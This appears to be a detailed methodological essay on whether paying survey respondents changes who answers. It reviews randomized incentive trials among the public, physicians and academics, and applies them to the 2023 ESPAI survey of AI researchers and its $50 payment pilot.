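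The findings about employer reviews apply only partly to AI surveys. In both cases, people with strong opinions may be keener to answer, and a reward gives others a reason to take part. Researchers who expect a catastrophe and those who think the subject is nonsense might both be keen to give their views. If payment brought in more people with views in between, the average estimate of the risk might barely change while the share of very high and very low answers fell. This would matter for ESPAI's result on extinction, because the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more can change even when the average does not.

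But the workers on Mechanical Turk had already accepted a paid task advertised as a survey about employer reviews, and two-thirds of them gave a rating for no extra money. Most AI authors never open ESPAI's survey. A reward that persuades someone to answer one more question may not persuade a stranger to start a 16-minute survey, and it may attract different kinds of people in the two cases. The 15 cents is also hard to compare with ESPAI's $50 because it was a 75% bonus on the workers' pay for the task. The research supports the idea that rewards can make a sample less lopsided, but it gives no good basis for estimating how much less lopsided ESPAI's sample became.

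### Reviews of research on payment and composition

Reviews of survey payment reach much firmer conclusions about how many people respond than about who responds. To supplement several earlier reviews, Singer and Ye's *The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys* (2013) systematically reviewed articles published in major journals since 2002. They also searched conference proceedings for unpublished papers, which is useful because journals are less likely to publish a study that finds payment didn't change who responded. In 2024, Soszynski cited their review for the need for more research on how payment affects data quality and sample composition.

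The changes in who responds that studies report are mostly demographic, since age and household size are easier to measure than interest. Research on household surveys has found that payment raises cooperation among ethnic minorities, larger households, the young and the less educated. Soszynski's paid respondents partly fit this pattern. They were younger than the unpaid ones, and more of them identified as Asian (9% compared with 2%) and lived in households of three or more (42% compared with 28%). These differences don't show whether the people who responded because of payment were less interested in energy. Similarly, if paying for an AI survey attracted more doctoral students, that wouldn't show whether the added respondents were less interested in AI.

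There is less evidence about payment in online surveys than in postal or telephone ones. Soszynski attributes this point to Abdelazeem and colleagues (2023), who reviewed 46 randomized trials of payment. This matters for ESPAI, which recruits and pays people online. In some web surveys, lotteries have also attracted disproportionately many women, so the form of a reward, as well as its value, can affect who responds.

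*Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) notes that survey researchers often use topic interest to explain errors, and that it affects both whether people take part and how they work out their answers. Paying people who find the subject dull might therefore make respondents less biased as a group but their answers less thoughtful. Soszynski looked for signs of this among the utility customers and found none. Paid respondents took 9 minutes 56 seconds on average and unpaid ones 10 minutes 20 seconds, a difference that was not significant. Paid respondents were also no more likely to give the same rating to every item in a list, a common sign of carelessness.

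## Studies that check paid samples against official records

Soszynski could show that paid utility customers differed from unpaid ones, but not which group was more like customers as a whole, because he had no answers from people who never replied. Some survey teams link their samples to government records of everyone's age, job or income, so they can compare the people who answered with those who didn't. If they also offer payment at random, they can check whether it made the respondents more like the population.

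These studies can show whether the extra respondents gained by paying people make a survey more accurate. Government records contain facts such as earnings, not opinions or interest in a topic, so the studies cannot show directly whether money attracts people who find a survey dull.

### A Norwegian survey with random payments

In April 2020, Norway's national statistics agency surveyed adults about how the first COVID-19 lockdown had affected their work. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) uses this survey to study nonresponse bias. The agency chose 10,000 residents at random and invited 92% of them, usually by both email and text message, to answer online. The study covers this online group. The survey closed on May 22, after six reminders.

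The agency offered people who finished the questionnaire a chance to win a prepaid card worth 1,000 kroner, or about $110. It randomly set each person's chance at 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% and stated it in every message, so the offers were worth between nothing and $11 on average.

Without payment, 45.7% of people finished the questionnaire. The rate was 47.5% with a 1% chance of winning, 47.6% with a 5% chance, 51.7% with a 7% chance and 51.6% with a 10% chance. Dutz and colleagues grouped the 1% and 5% offers as "low" and the 7% and 10% offers as "high", then compared the respondents in each group with the whole population.

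| Group | Finished the survey | Monthly earnings before lockdown | Employed before lockdown | Employed after lockdown | Lost employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | – | $3,096 | 56.7% | 49.4% | 9.1% |
| Respondents, no payment | 45.7% | $3,667 | 62.9% | 57.1% | 7.9% |
| Respondents, low payment | 47.5% | $3,820 | 66.0% | 58.1% | 9.5% |
| Respondents, high payment | 51.6% | $4,030 | 67.5% | 57.7% | 11.2% |

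Before the lockdown, the unpaid respondents earned 18% more than the population, and the respondents in the high-payment group earned 30% more. The employment gap between respondents and the population was also larger in the high-payment group, at 10.8 percentage points compared with 6.2 in the unpaid group. After the lockdown, both gaps were about the same with and without payment. The unpaid sample slightly underestimated how many people had lost employment, and the high-payment sample overestimated it.

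The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research centre at the University of Chicago, warned in its summary of the result that raising payment to reduce nonresponse bias can backfire. The *Review of Economic Studies* has since accepted the paper by Dutz and colleagues, with the same main findings in its abstract.

However, chance may explain much of the growth in the gap. Dutz and colleagues compared every payment group with the same population average, but the groups differed somewhat before anyone answered. According to the paper's appendix, average earnings before the lockdown among everyone invited, including those who never replied, were $3,026 in the unpaid group and about $3,305 in the high-payment group. Respondents in the unpaid group earned $640 more than their own group's average, and those in the high-payment group earned about $725 more. The employment gap, calculated the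 same way, was 7.5 points in the unpaid group and 9.0 in the high-payment group. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

Dutz and colleagues found no significant difference in earnings among the five original groups (p = 0.11). But a difference too small to be significant can still distort a comparison between groups, so the safer conclusion is that payment raised participation by 6 percentage points without making the sample more like the population.

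The survey answers also differed between groups. Among unpaid respondents, 3.4% said they had been furloughed or had become unemployed, compared with 6.8% in the high-payment group. The shares who had applied for unemployment benefits were 7.5% and 10.4%. Payment does not seem to have made people less truthful. Their answers about benefit applications matched official records in 98% of cases, and this rate was about the same in every payment group.

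Researchers can check for nonresponse bias without official records by comparing the answers of groups randomly assigned different payments. If the people who answer are no different from those who don't, the groups should give the same answers on average, apart from chance, so a clear difference is evidence of bias. But similar answers are not evidence that a survey is unbiased, because a payment that doubles everyone's chance of responding leaves the bias unchanged.

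Dutz and colleagues weighted the respondents by age, sex, schooling and immigration status. This cut the pre-lockdown earnings gap by roughly half in both the unpaid and high-payment groups. But in the high-payment group, it more than doubled the error in the share of people who had lost employment, from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. The people who answered evidently still differed from others of the same age and education.

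### Identifying the marginal respondents

Random payment also allows a survey team to estimate what its marginal respondents are like, although it cannot tell which individuals they are. Since the paid and unpaid groups are alike apart from chance, the unpaid respondents show roughly how many people in the paid group would have answered anyway, and what those people would have said. Subtracting them leaves the people who answered because of the money:

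average among marginal respondents = (paid rate × paid average − unpaid rate × unpaid average) ÷ (paid rate − unpaid rate)

In the invented example, payment adds 9 points to everyone's response rate. Without payment, 8.4% of researchers answer and 36% of those are interested in AI risk, so interested respondents make up 3.0% of everyone invited. With payment, 17.4% answer and 22% of those are interested, which is 3.9% of everyone invited. The formula gives (3.9 − 3.0) ÷ 9.0, or 10%, which matches the share of researchers in the field who are interested in AI risk.

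Dutz and colleagues compared the Norwegian high-payment group with the unpaid group to estimate how marginal respondents, who answered because of the payment, differed from people who would have answered anyway. Marginal respondents had earned an estimated $6,806 a month before the lockdown, compared with $3,666 for the others, and an estimated 32% had been furloughed or had lost their jobs, compared with 3%. But the same method also produces an impossible estimate that 102% of marginal respondents had been employed before the lockdown.

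That figure has a standard error of 20 points, so the true share could easily be below 100%. The estimates are imprecise because the formula divides by the difference between the two response rates, which was only about 6 points in Norway. Dividing by such a small number made any chance difference between the groups about 17 times larger. If the high-payment respondents' earnings were inflated by the same $279 as the earnings of everyone invited in their group, removing that amount would lower the estimate for marginal respondents from about $6,800 to $4,400.

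The same imprecision makes it hard to tell whether marginal respondents differ from the others in age, sex, schooling or immigration status. Dutz and colleagues found no significant differences on these measures and took that as a sign that the people drawn in by payment differed in traits that surveys don't usually record. But their estimate that 39% of marginal respondents were women, compared with 54% of the others, has a standard error of 18 points, so they could have missed a large difference.

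Survey teams rarely collect the data needed for this calculation. Dutz and colleagues reviewed papers published in five leading economics journals between 2015 and 2020. Of the surveys that researchers ran themselves, 52% offered an incentive, but only two papers varied it at random. One, by Coffman and colleagues (2019), found little sign that payment changed who answered. Dutz and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that, for all but one of the traits examined, the study was too small to detect a meaningful difference.

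### The assumption that payment puts nobody off

The formula assumes that everyone who would answer without payment would also answer with it, an assumption economists call monotonicity. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015), a statistics paper that uses survey payments as an example, gives the usual justification. Payment makes up for a lack of other reasons to take part, so someone who answers for a small reward should also answer for a larger one.

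Nobody can check this assumption person by person, because each person receives only one offer. The Norwegian response rates rose or stayed level as the offers increased, as the assumption predicts, but they would also have risen if payment had attracted many people and put off a few. If crowding out does put some people off, the formula will give the wrong answer.

The size of the error depends on which researchers payment puts off. Suppose that for every 1,000 AI researchers invited, payment attracts 100 new respondents, 10 of them interested in AI risk, but drives away 10 interested researchers who would have answered without payment. The response rate rises from 8.4% to 17.4%, but the number of interested respondents stays at 30. The formula would therefore give the interested share of the new respondents as 0%, when it is actually 10%. If the 10 researchers driven away had been uninterested,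 the formula would give 11%, close to the true share.

The formula also assumes that payment does not change people's answers. In Norway, Dutz and colleagues could check this assumption for facts in the official records, but not for opinions.

### People who never notice the invitation

Official records show that in Norway's high-payment group, the people who did not answer had earned only about $2,500 a month before the lockdown, well below the population average. So even if the marginal respondents earned more than other respondents, the people who still refused did not earn even more.

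Dutz and colleagues think this is because there were two kinds of nonrespondent. Some people saw the email invitation and declined, perhaps because they were busy and well paid. Others never noticed it, and may have had weaker ties to the labour market. Offering more money can persuade only people who see the offer.

To separate the two, Dutz and colleagues looked at who answered before and after the last reminder to all nonrespondents, on April 27. They assumed that answering requires a person both to notice an invitation and to find the offer good enough. This gave them the following groups:

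| When people answered | Share of everyone invited | Monthly earnings before lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reminder, with or without payment | 38.4% | $3,746 |
| Before the reminder, only with high payment | 5.1% | $6,766 |
| After the reminder, with or without payment | 7.2% | $3,244 |
| After the reminder, only with high payment | 0.9% | Too few to estimate reliably |
| Never | 48.4% | Unknown from the survey alone |

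People who answered after the reminder earned less than those who had answered earlier, and their earnings were close to the population average. People who answered only because of the payment seem instead to have earned more, although that estimate is again very imprecise.

Some late respondents may have read the first emails and put off answering, so their differences from early respondents don't prove that they had missed those emails. The survey also can't show how many people never noticed any invitation. Dutz and colleagues assumed 40%, after consulting survey specialists at the statistics agency, and got largely similar results with 32% or 48%.

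They then used this model to estimate the population's average earnings from the survey alone. For earnings before the lockdown, it gave a range of $4,171 to $4,376, when the true figure was $3,096. This was far closer to the truth than the $5,813 to $8,463 from a simpler model that treated all nonrespondents as the same kind of person, but not as close as the plain average of the unpaid respondents, $3,667. For earnings after the lockdown, the new model's range of $2,342 to $3,546 included the true figure of $2,981.

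*A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a method that does not need random payment. It measures how late respondents differ from early ones and assumes that people who never answer differ from late respondents in a related way. In Norway, this method would at least have gotten the direction of the earnings difference right, since late respondents earned less than early ones and nonrespondents earned even less.

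Reminders had less effect in REACT-1, a large COVID-19 study, than they did in Norway. *Strategies to Increase Response Rate and Reduce Nonresponse Bias*, which analyses experiments within REACT-1, found that changing the number, order and content of invitations and reminders made little difference to response rates, while offering money made a much larger difference. But the REACT-1 team could not tell how many nonrespondents had never received the invitation letter.

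In an emailed survey of AI researchers, a larger reward can only persuade people who read the invitation. If senior scientists miss more invitations than students because they get more email, raising the reward from $50 to $100 won't correct the imbalance. It may make it worse by attracting more of the students who do read the invitation.

### Studies where payment may have reduced bias

A German experiment gave somewhat more encouraging results. *The Effect of Differential Incentives on Attrition Bias* (Felderer, Müller and colleagues, 2018) covers 6,282 households that had taken part in the first two rounds of PASS, a yearly survey focused on people with low incomes and people receiving welfare benefits. For the third round, the survey team randomly chose some households to receive €10 in cash with the invitation letter. It promised the others a €5 lottery ticket for each family member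 who completed a questionnaire.

Felderer and colleagues found that 85.5% of households in the cash group took part again, compared with 79.4% in the lottery-ticket group. They then checked government employment records for about 5,000 heads of household, including those who had dropped out. Among respondents in the lottery-ticket group, high earners were significantly over-represented and low earners significantly under-represented. In the cash group, no income category was significantly over- or under-represented.

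Felderer and colleagues conclude that the cash reduced bias, but the evidence that the two groups differed is weak because their confidence intervals overlapped for every income category. The cash also differed from the lottery ticket in three ways: it was money, it came in advance and it was worth twice as much. Everyone in the experiment had already answered the survey twice, so cash might work differently on people receiving a first invitation.

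One result from the cash group suggests that payment may put some people off. People born outside Germany were significantly under-represented in that group but not in the lottery-ticket group. Felderer and colleagues suggest that some of them may not have understood why they had been sent money and became suspicious. The two groups' confidence intervals overlapped for this trait too, so the difference may be due to chance.

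Much larger payments had a clearer effect in a COVID-19 antibody study by several of the economists who worked on the Norwegian survey. In *What Drives (Gaps in) Scientific Study Participation?*, Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues (2023) report that 6% of people took part when offered nothing, 17% when offered $100 and 29% when offered $500. At the lower amounts, ethnic minorities and poor households were under-represented. *Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research* (Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports that high payments raised participation in every group, but most in the under-represented ones, which made the sample representative by race, income and health-related measures such as the share of people without insurance.

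The antibody study offered some people $500, while the best offer in Norway was worth $11 on average. If payment put nobody off, it attracted 79% of those who took part in the antibody study for $500, but only 11% of those who answered in Norway's high-payment group. Payment can change the overall sample a great deal, for better or worse, if few people would answer without it, but not much if most would answer anyway, even when the people it attracts are very unusual.

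The German experiment and the antibody study both checked respondents' income. Payment seems more likely to affect who responds by income than by other traits, so these results may not carry over to interest in the topic.

Researchers who don't reply to a survey are easier to check than nonrespondents from the general public, because publication databases cover many of them. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) matched the researchers on its invitation list to their publications and grants, and randomly varied both payment and reminders. About 4.5% of researchers who got payment and two reminders completed the survey, compared with 1.9% of those who got neither. The study randomized payment and reminders so that it could use the economist James Heckman's statistical correction, which uses the resulting differences in response rates to estimate how respondents differ from nonrespondents.

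The Norwegian data suggest caution about that correction. Dutz and colleagues applied a Heckman model to their survey and estimated employment before the lockdown at 83%. The true figure was 57%, and the unpaid respondents' uncorrected figure, 63%, was much closer to it.

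## Payment trials among physicians, academics and other professionals

Most experiments on survey payment have involved the general public. AI researchers are busier than most people and many earn much more, so $50 may do less to persuade them. Few payment trials have involved AI researchers, but physicians are a reasonable stand-in because they are also busy and well paid. Survey teams have run payment trials among physicians for decades, and have run a few among university researchers.

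*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) gives one estimate of what researchers think their time is worth. It draws on a survey that asked American professors how much salary they would give up to do less administrative work, and the median professor would pay $68 to avoid an hour of it. At that rate, 16 minutes is worth about $18, well below the $50 payment for a 16-minute survey. For someone who works 40 hours a week, $50 is less than normal pay for 16 minutes only if their salary is above about $390,000. Some scientists at AI companies earn more than that, but few academics do.

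### How response varies with the amount

*Monetary Incentives and Response Rates in Household Surveys*, by Caporaso, Mercer and colleagues, combines 55 experiments on the general public to estimate how much payments of different sizes raise the response rate. The table gives some of the estimates, in percentage points above the rate with no payment, with payments in 2012 dollars.

| Amount | Mail, prepaid | Telephone, prepaid | Telephone, promised | In person |
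|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| $5 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| $10 | 22 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| $20 | 27 | 18 | 6 | 9 |
| $50 | 35 | 24 | 8 | 12 |

The first few dollars have the largest effect. In mail surveys, sending $5 raises the response rate by 16 percentage points, and sending $50 raises it by only 19 more. Above $5, each doubling adds about 6 points when the money comes by mail, but little more than 1 point when an interviewer promises it by telephone. If AI researchers behaved the same way, raising a promised reward from $50 to $100 would bring in very few more respondents.

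Telephone surveys gained less from promising $50 than from paying $5 in advance. The timing of payment mattered least in face-to-face surveys. The table has no column for promised payment in mail surveys because only two groups in the 55 experiments received that offer.

Some of the estimates for larger payments are extrapolations, including those for prepayments above about $7, which no telephone experiment tested. Caporaso and colleagues left web surveys and physicians to future research and described the evidence on sample composition as mixed.

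A more recent mail experiment by Lasky-Fink and Rogers, with 3,037 people, casts doubt on the advantage of paying in advance. Payment raised the response rate by 5 to 18 percentage points, and promised payments worked about as well as prepaid ones of the same size. If that holds more widely, ESPAI loses little by paying people only after they answer, and saves a lot of money.

### Cash offers to physicians

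VanGeest, Johnson and Welch reviewed 66 reports in *Methodologies for Improving Response Rates in Surveys of Physicians* (2007) and concluded that even small payments raise physicians' response rates, while token gifts have much less effect. Cho, Johnson and VanGeest pooled 48 studies in *Enhancing Surveys of Health Care Professionals* (2013) to compare ways of raising response rates. Neither review was designed to measure how payment changes the mix of respondents.

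Two American trials suggest that doctors are no less sensitive to money than the public. Pit, Vo and Pyakurel (2014) thought doctors would probably be less sensitive because they earn more. Their paper, *The effectiveness of recruitment strategies on general practitioner's survey response rates*, reviewed 23 randomized trials among family doctors.

Asch and colleagues (1998) sent 1,000 primary care physicians a survey about cancer screening with either $2 or $5 enclosed. The response rate was 15 percentage points higher with $5 than with $2, compared with a difference of only about 6 points expected from estimates for the general public. Keating, Zaslavsky and Goldstein (2008) compared cheques for $20 and $50 among physicians in northern California who treated lung or colorectal cancer. After the first mailing, 30.8% of those sent $20 replied, as did just over 42% of those sent $50. This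 11-point difference is also larger than the 8 points expected from the estimates for the general public. These comparisons are rough because the surveys differed in many other ways, but they provide no evidence that high earners ignore modest sums.

The difference an extra $3 made fits better with the view of prepaid money as a gift than with the idea that it pays for a doctor's time. The $3 would buy only a minute or two of work, and the doctors could keep it whether or not they replied. ESPAI promises its reward rather than prepaying it, so the trial is weaker evidence about ESPAI than its large effect might suggest.

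James, Ziegenfuss and colleagues (2011) tested the timing of payment on physicians who had not answered earlier mailings of a survey about ethical and moral beliefs. They sent some physicians $25 immediately, in cash or by cheque, and promised others a $25 cheque. Pit and colleagues calculate that paying in advance multiplied the odds of a reply by 2.9, compared with a promise. Among those paid in advance, 34% of those sent cash replied, compared with 20% of those sent a cheque. Perhaps some doctors didn't think a $25 cheque was worth the trouble of depositing. A gift card from an unfamiliar payment company might have the same drawback for AI researchers.

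These trials mostly used paper questionnaires. The physician survey most like ESPAI was a web-only study by Dykema, Stevenson and colleagues (2011). They randomly chose 3,550 American general internists and promised each of them either nothing, entry into a $200 lottery, $50 or $100. They also varied whether the internists got a letter in advance, and whether that letter contained $2. Their paper, *Effects of Incentives and Prenotification on Response Rates and Costs*, reports that response rates were highest in the groups promised $100 and $50. So a promised payment can persuade well-paid professionals to answer an online survey, even without money up front.

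In another online trial, Alison Turnbull and colleagues emailed 1,850 American intensive care physicians and offered some of them an Amazon payment. These physicians could choose the amount, within limits, and the payment was available to the first 100 who responded. The team wanted to know how the offer affected the number of replies, how many people finished, how soon they replied and how long they spent on the questions. The trial's stated aims did not include finding out whether the offer attracted a different sort of physician.

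### Lotteries and donations

A survey team with a limited budget may prefer a lottery or a charitable donation to paying every respondent. The table shows four trials from the review by Pit and colleagues, each comparing one or more offers with no reward. An odds ratio of 2 means the offer doubled the odds of a reply. The last column applies each odds ratio to an imaginary survey that 15% of people would answer without a reward.

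| Offer to doctors | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | A 15% response rate would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 in cash | 3.14 | 2.37 to 4.15 | 36% |
| £5 in cash | 2.22 | 1.66 to 2.98 | 28% |
| $1 bill | 1.86 | 1.34 to 2.57 | 25% |
| AU$2 scratch lottery ticket | 1.78 | 1.23 to 2.60 | 24% |
| Lottery for a weekend trip | 1.31 | 1.02 to 1.70 | 19% |
| £10 donation to charity | 1.20 | 0.85 to 1.69 | 17% |
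| £5 donation to charity | 1.12 | 0.79 to 1.57 | 17% |

The cash and donation figures in pounds are the most useful because they come from a single trial. Deehan and colleagues (1997) sent 3,584 family doctors in England and Wales a survey about patients who misuse alcohol. Cash clearly raised the response rate. £10 worked better than £5, and paying the doctor £5 did far more than donating £10 to charity. The donations may have had no effect, since both of their confidence intervals include 1.

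This could affect the mix of countries in ESPAI. AI Impacts warned that people in some countries could choose only the donation. If AI researchers respond as these doctors did, payment will have raised the response rate mainly in countries where people could take the money. Researchers in the donation-only countries would then make up a smaller share of the sample than if the survey had offered no payment. The effect on the results depends on how many such countries there were and whether researchers there hold different views.

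How a lottery's prizes are divided seems to affect response rates. In a Scottish survey about ingrowing toenails, doctors were more likely to reply when offered one chance to win six bottles of champagne than when offered six chances to win one bottle (odds ratio 1.47), although both lotteries gave away the same amount of champagne.

Halpern, Kohn and colleagues (2011) tested lotteries more systematically in three trials among clinicians. The first compared a small chance of a large prize, a large chance of a small prize, and no reward. Neither lottery did better than no reward. The other two trials compared a lottery with a fixed payment of the same average value. The team sent the payment with the questionnaire in one trial and promised it in the other. Matching the average value separates the effect of the reward's form from the effect of its size. Otherwise, a lottery might do worse than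 a $50 payment because it is worth less, like the vouchers in the German website survey.

### Trials among university researchers

Dykema, Stevenson and colleagues (2012) invited university faculty to a web survey by email, by letter, or by a letter with $2 inside (*Effects of E-Mailed Versus Mailed Invitations and Incentives on Response Rates*). More people responded to the letters than to the email, but adding $2 did not significantly raise the response rate, even though similar sums had done so among physicians.

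The National Survey of Academic Researchers, which also supplied the data for *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, included a much larger trial between October 2022 and March 2023. The survey team collected professors' email addresses from the websites of 158 American universities (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023, *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*). *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* reports that the team emailed 131,672 people, of whom 3.3% completed the survey. The team randomly offered each person nothing, a lottery for a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both the lottery and the vote. It also randomly assigned each person zero, one or two reminders.

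In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, about 2.0% of professors completed the survey with no reward or reminder. Offering either a lottery or a charity vote raised the completion rate by 0.3 percentage points, and offering both raised it by 0.8. Sending two reminders raised it by 1.9 points. The paper doesn't estimate the effects of the lottery and the charity vote separately, so it doesn't show which worked better.

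These two kinds of reward had done least to raise response rates among physicians, and neither guaranteed professors any money. The trial is strong evidence that cheap rewards do little to persuade academics to respond, but we can infer little from it about a guaranteed $50, which Grace and colleagues tested on AI researchers later in 2023.

### Which trials checked who answered

This section covers 15 randomized trials, counting Halpern's three separately, in which a survey team offered physicians or academics money, a lottery or a donation. Four report whether the offer's effect differed between groups. A fifth, the professor survey, compared its respondents with everyone invited, but pooled all the offers. The other ten mainly report how many people replied, how quickly or fully they replied, or what it cost.

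Keating and colleagues found similar gaps in response rates between the $20 and $50 groups when they split physicians by sex and by year of graduation. So the extra $30 did not mainly attract recent graduates, who might have needed the money more. But because every physician in the trial received a cheque, the trial can't show whether the first $20 changed who responded.

Two other trials compared types of doctor. James and colleagues found that the effect of the $25 payment's form and timing did not differ by type of doctor. The Australian scratch ticket seemed to raise response more among family doctors than among specialists, but the difference could be due to chance.

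The faculty web survey produced the most encouraging result. Dykema and colleagues report that mailed invitations made respondents more demographically representative of the faculty, especially when the letter contained $2. The $2 did not significantly raise the response rate, and part of the improvement in representativeness came from the letter itself.

None of these four comparisons involved opinions or interest in the survey's topic. Pit and colleagues cite evidence that physicians who answer surveys differ little from those who don't, which some researchers attribute to physicians being similar to one another. This is weak evidence that the same holds for AI researchers, who share a profession but disagree widely about extinction.

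In the professor survey, Myers and colleagues checked more traits than the other research teams did. Respondents were slightly more likely than the population to be full professors and less likely to hold adjunct or clinical posts, and medical and health researchers were clearly under-represented. Respondents' universities received about 4% to 6% less research funding than nonrespondents' did, and respondents' average publications, citations and grants were within a few per cent of the population's. Because the team knew these facts about many nonrespondents and had assigned the rewards at random, it could repeat the comparison for each offer to see whether the lottery or the charity vote attracted a different kind of professor.

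*Money, Time, and Grant Design* used its random offers, through Heckman's correction, to look for hidden differences between what more and less willing professors would say. It first estimated each professor's chance of responding from the reward, the reminders, and the person's rank, field and university. It then used that chance to calculate a correction term, which is larger for people who were less likely to respond. If reluctant people think differently, respondents' answers should vary with this term.

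The paper applied the test to how professors would change their research if they received a larger or longer grant. None of the five answers varied significantly with the correction term. When professors traded the size of a grant against its length, three of the four versions of the analysis found signs of selection that were significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* also found little evidence of selection.

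This is the closest any of the 15 trials came to testing whether paid respondents hold different opinions, but it mostly tests whether people who answer after reminders do. The reminders changed the response rate much more than the rewards did, so they supply most of the variation the method needs. People who answer after a second reminder may be forgetful or busy, and needn't resemble people who answer for money. In Norway, late respondents seemed to earn less than early ones, while respondents attracted by payment seemed to earn more. Strong opinions are also less likely to motivate people to answer a survey about grants and working hours than one about the future of AI.

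### Paying journal referees

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, tested payment on about 1,500 academics refereeing for the *Journal of Public Economics*. Referees assess papers for journals, usually unpaid, and often take longer than the editors would like. One group had six weeks to submit a report and another had four. A third had four weeks and was offered $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told a fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took.

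The shorter deadline cut the median time by about 12 days, and the $100 cut it by about 8 more. But none of the treatments had much effect on whether people agreed to write a report, which is the decision most like agreeing to answer a survey. Someone who has accepted already intends to do the work, so the money only has to get them to do it sooner. A report also takes far longer than the 16-minute ESPAI survey, so $100 for a report is a much lower hourly rate than $50 for the survey.

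The experiment also tested for crowding out. After the payments stopped, the referees who had been eligible for them were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline. The treatments also didn't noticeably affect the quality of reports or how quickly the referees worked for other journals. This is reassuring for a survey repeated in the same field every year or two, although referees have a continuing relationship with a journal that most AI authors don't have with AI Impacts.

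Tenured professors were less sensitive to the money than other referees, and more sensitive to having their review times published. If senior AI researchers are similar, a flat $50 will mostly attract their junior colleagues. Keating's results suggest otherwise, since the larger cheque worked about equally well on physicians who had graduated at different times. But those physicians were all qualified doctors, while a list of AI authors includes both doctoral students and professors. Incomes therefore probably vary more among the AI authors, so payment could change the balance between junior and senior respondents more than it did among physicians.

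## The randomized payment trial in the 2023 survey of AI authors

In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested payment on AI researchers and found that $50 brought in more replies, so this effect no longer has to be inferred from studies of physicians and professors. The trial was too small to determine reliably whether payment changed which kinds of researchers replied, and the team has reported only the effect on the response rate.

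### How the team ran the trial

According to AI Impacts, the team shuffled its list of 20,066 email addresses in Google Sheets, then assigned the first 1,003 to a paid group and the next 1,003 to an unpaid group. Each group was 5% of the list. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the groups before the invitations went out was due to chance.

Both groups received an announcement on October 5, an invitation on October 11, and a reminder on October 13. The invitation offered the paid group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered the other group nothing. Grace and colleagues report that response was "substantially higher" in the paid group. They therefore extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group, and sent invitations to the remaining 18,060 addresses on October 15.

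The result rules out the worst form of crowding out, in which offering money drives away more researchers than it attracts. The offer could still have put some people off. The group's overall response rate may also understate the effect of the money itself, because people in some countries could choose only the donation.

Neither the paper's methods appendix nor AI Impacts' page about the survey gives the two response rates or compares the two groups' answers. Grace and colleagues preregistered the survey and posted its anonymized data on the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research materials. Anyone could use the data to compare the groups if the files record which group each respondent belonged to and when they answered. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* also comes with the source data, along with open-source code.

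The missing response rates matter because a "substantial" increase could be of very different sizes, and its size limits how much payment could have changed the sample. Suppose 8% of researchers answer unpaid and payment puts nobody off. If payment raises the rate to 11%, people who answer only if paid make up 27% of the paid sample, and if it raises the rate to 15%, they make up 47%. Suppose also that 30% of those who answer unpaid are strongly interested in AI risk, but only 10% of those who answer only if paid are. Payment would then lower the interested share from 30% to about 25% in the first case and 21% in the second.

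### A comparison that lasted a few days

The paid and unpaid groups could be compared cleanly only until the unpaid group learned about the payment. AI Impacts gives October 15 as the end of the pilot, so the comparison lasted about four days and covered one invitation and one reminder. It may have lasted slightly longer if the unpaid group first heard about the payment in its next reminder, on October 18. After that, both groups had the same offer, so their final response rates can't show what would have happened without payment.

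Because the comparison covers only four days, it is hard to distinguish people who answered because of the money from people who would have answered anyway but did so sooner. The $100 offered to journal referees mainly sped up people who had already agreed to write a report. Similarly, a researcher who would have answered the AI survey without payment on its ninth day might have answered on the first day for $50. In the four-day comparison, that person counts as an extra respondent, although payment changed only the date of the reply. If there were many such people, payment changed the final sample less than the early response rates suggest.

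The early cutoff also reduced the number of respondents available for comparison. In the 2022 round, AI Impacts got response rates of 8% to 9% from its first invitations and about 17% after several reminders, so roughly half the replies came after a reminder. The 2023 trial included only one reminder before all groups received the same offer, so many slower respondents had probably not answered yet.

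If 15% of researchers answered with payment and 8% without, keeping the unpaid group unpaid until the end would have lost the survey about 70 of its 2,778 respondents. That seems a small loss for a comparison covering the full survey period. The team may have found it awkward to pay one author $50 and offer a co-author nothing for the same work. By October 15, it had also achieved its stated purpose, which was to learn how payment affected the response rate.

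The 18,060 people outside the trial could make the early comparison somewhat more useful. Like the people in the trial, they were a random part of the list and got their first reminder two days after the invitation, so an analyst could compare their first four days with the unpaid group's. The match isn't perfect, since the main invitations went out on a Sunday and the trial's on a Wednesday. Including these people also wouldn't enlarge the unpaid group, whose small number of respondents would still limit the comparison.

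### What the trial could have detected

How much the trial could reveal depends partly on how many people in each group answered. If the unpaid group had stayed unpaid until the survey closed, and 8% of it had answered compared with 15% of the paid group, there would have been about 80 unpaid respondents and 150 paid ones, from 1,003 people in each group. The 15% is the response rate for the whole survey, and the 8% is a guess that assumes payment almost doubles response.

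The trial was large enough to measure how payment affects the response rate, because that comparison includes everyone invited, whether or not they answered. A gap of 7 percentage points is about five times its standard error. Even if payment had raised the rate only from 8% to 12%, the trial would have had a better than 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Comparing the mix of respondents is much harder because only those who answered count. Researchers often design a trial to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the real difference is of a given size. For a trait that a share *s* of respondents have, the smallest difference the trial could detect with that power is roughly:

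smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √[*s* × (1 − *s*) × (1/80 + 1/150)]

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A difference has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the trial to reach significance four times out of five. If *s* is 30%, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, so the smallest detectable difference is about 18 points.

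This is larger than the shift of about 13 points in the earlier invented example, where the interested share of respondents fell from 36% to 22%. With 80 and 150 respondents, the trial would have had about a 55% chance of detecting a shift of that size.

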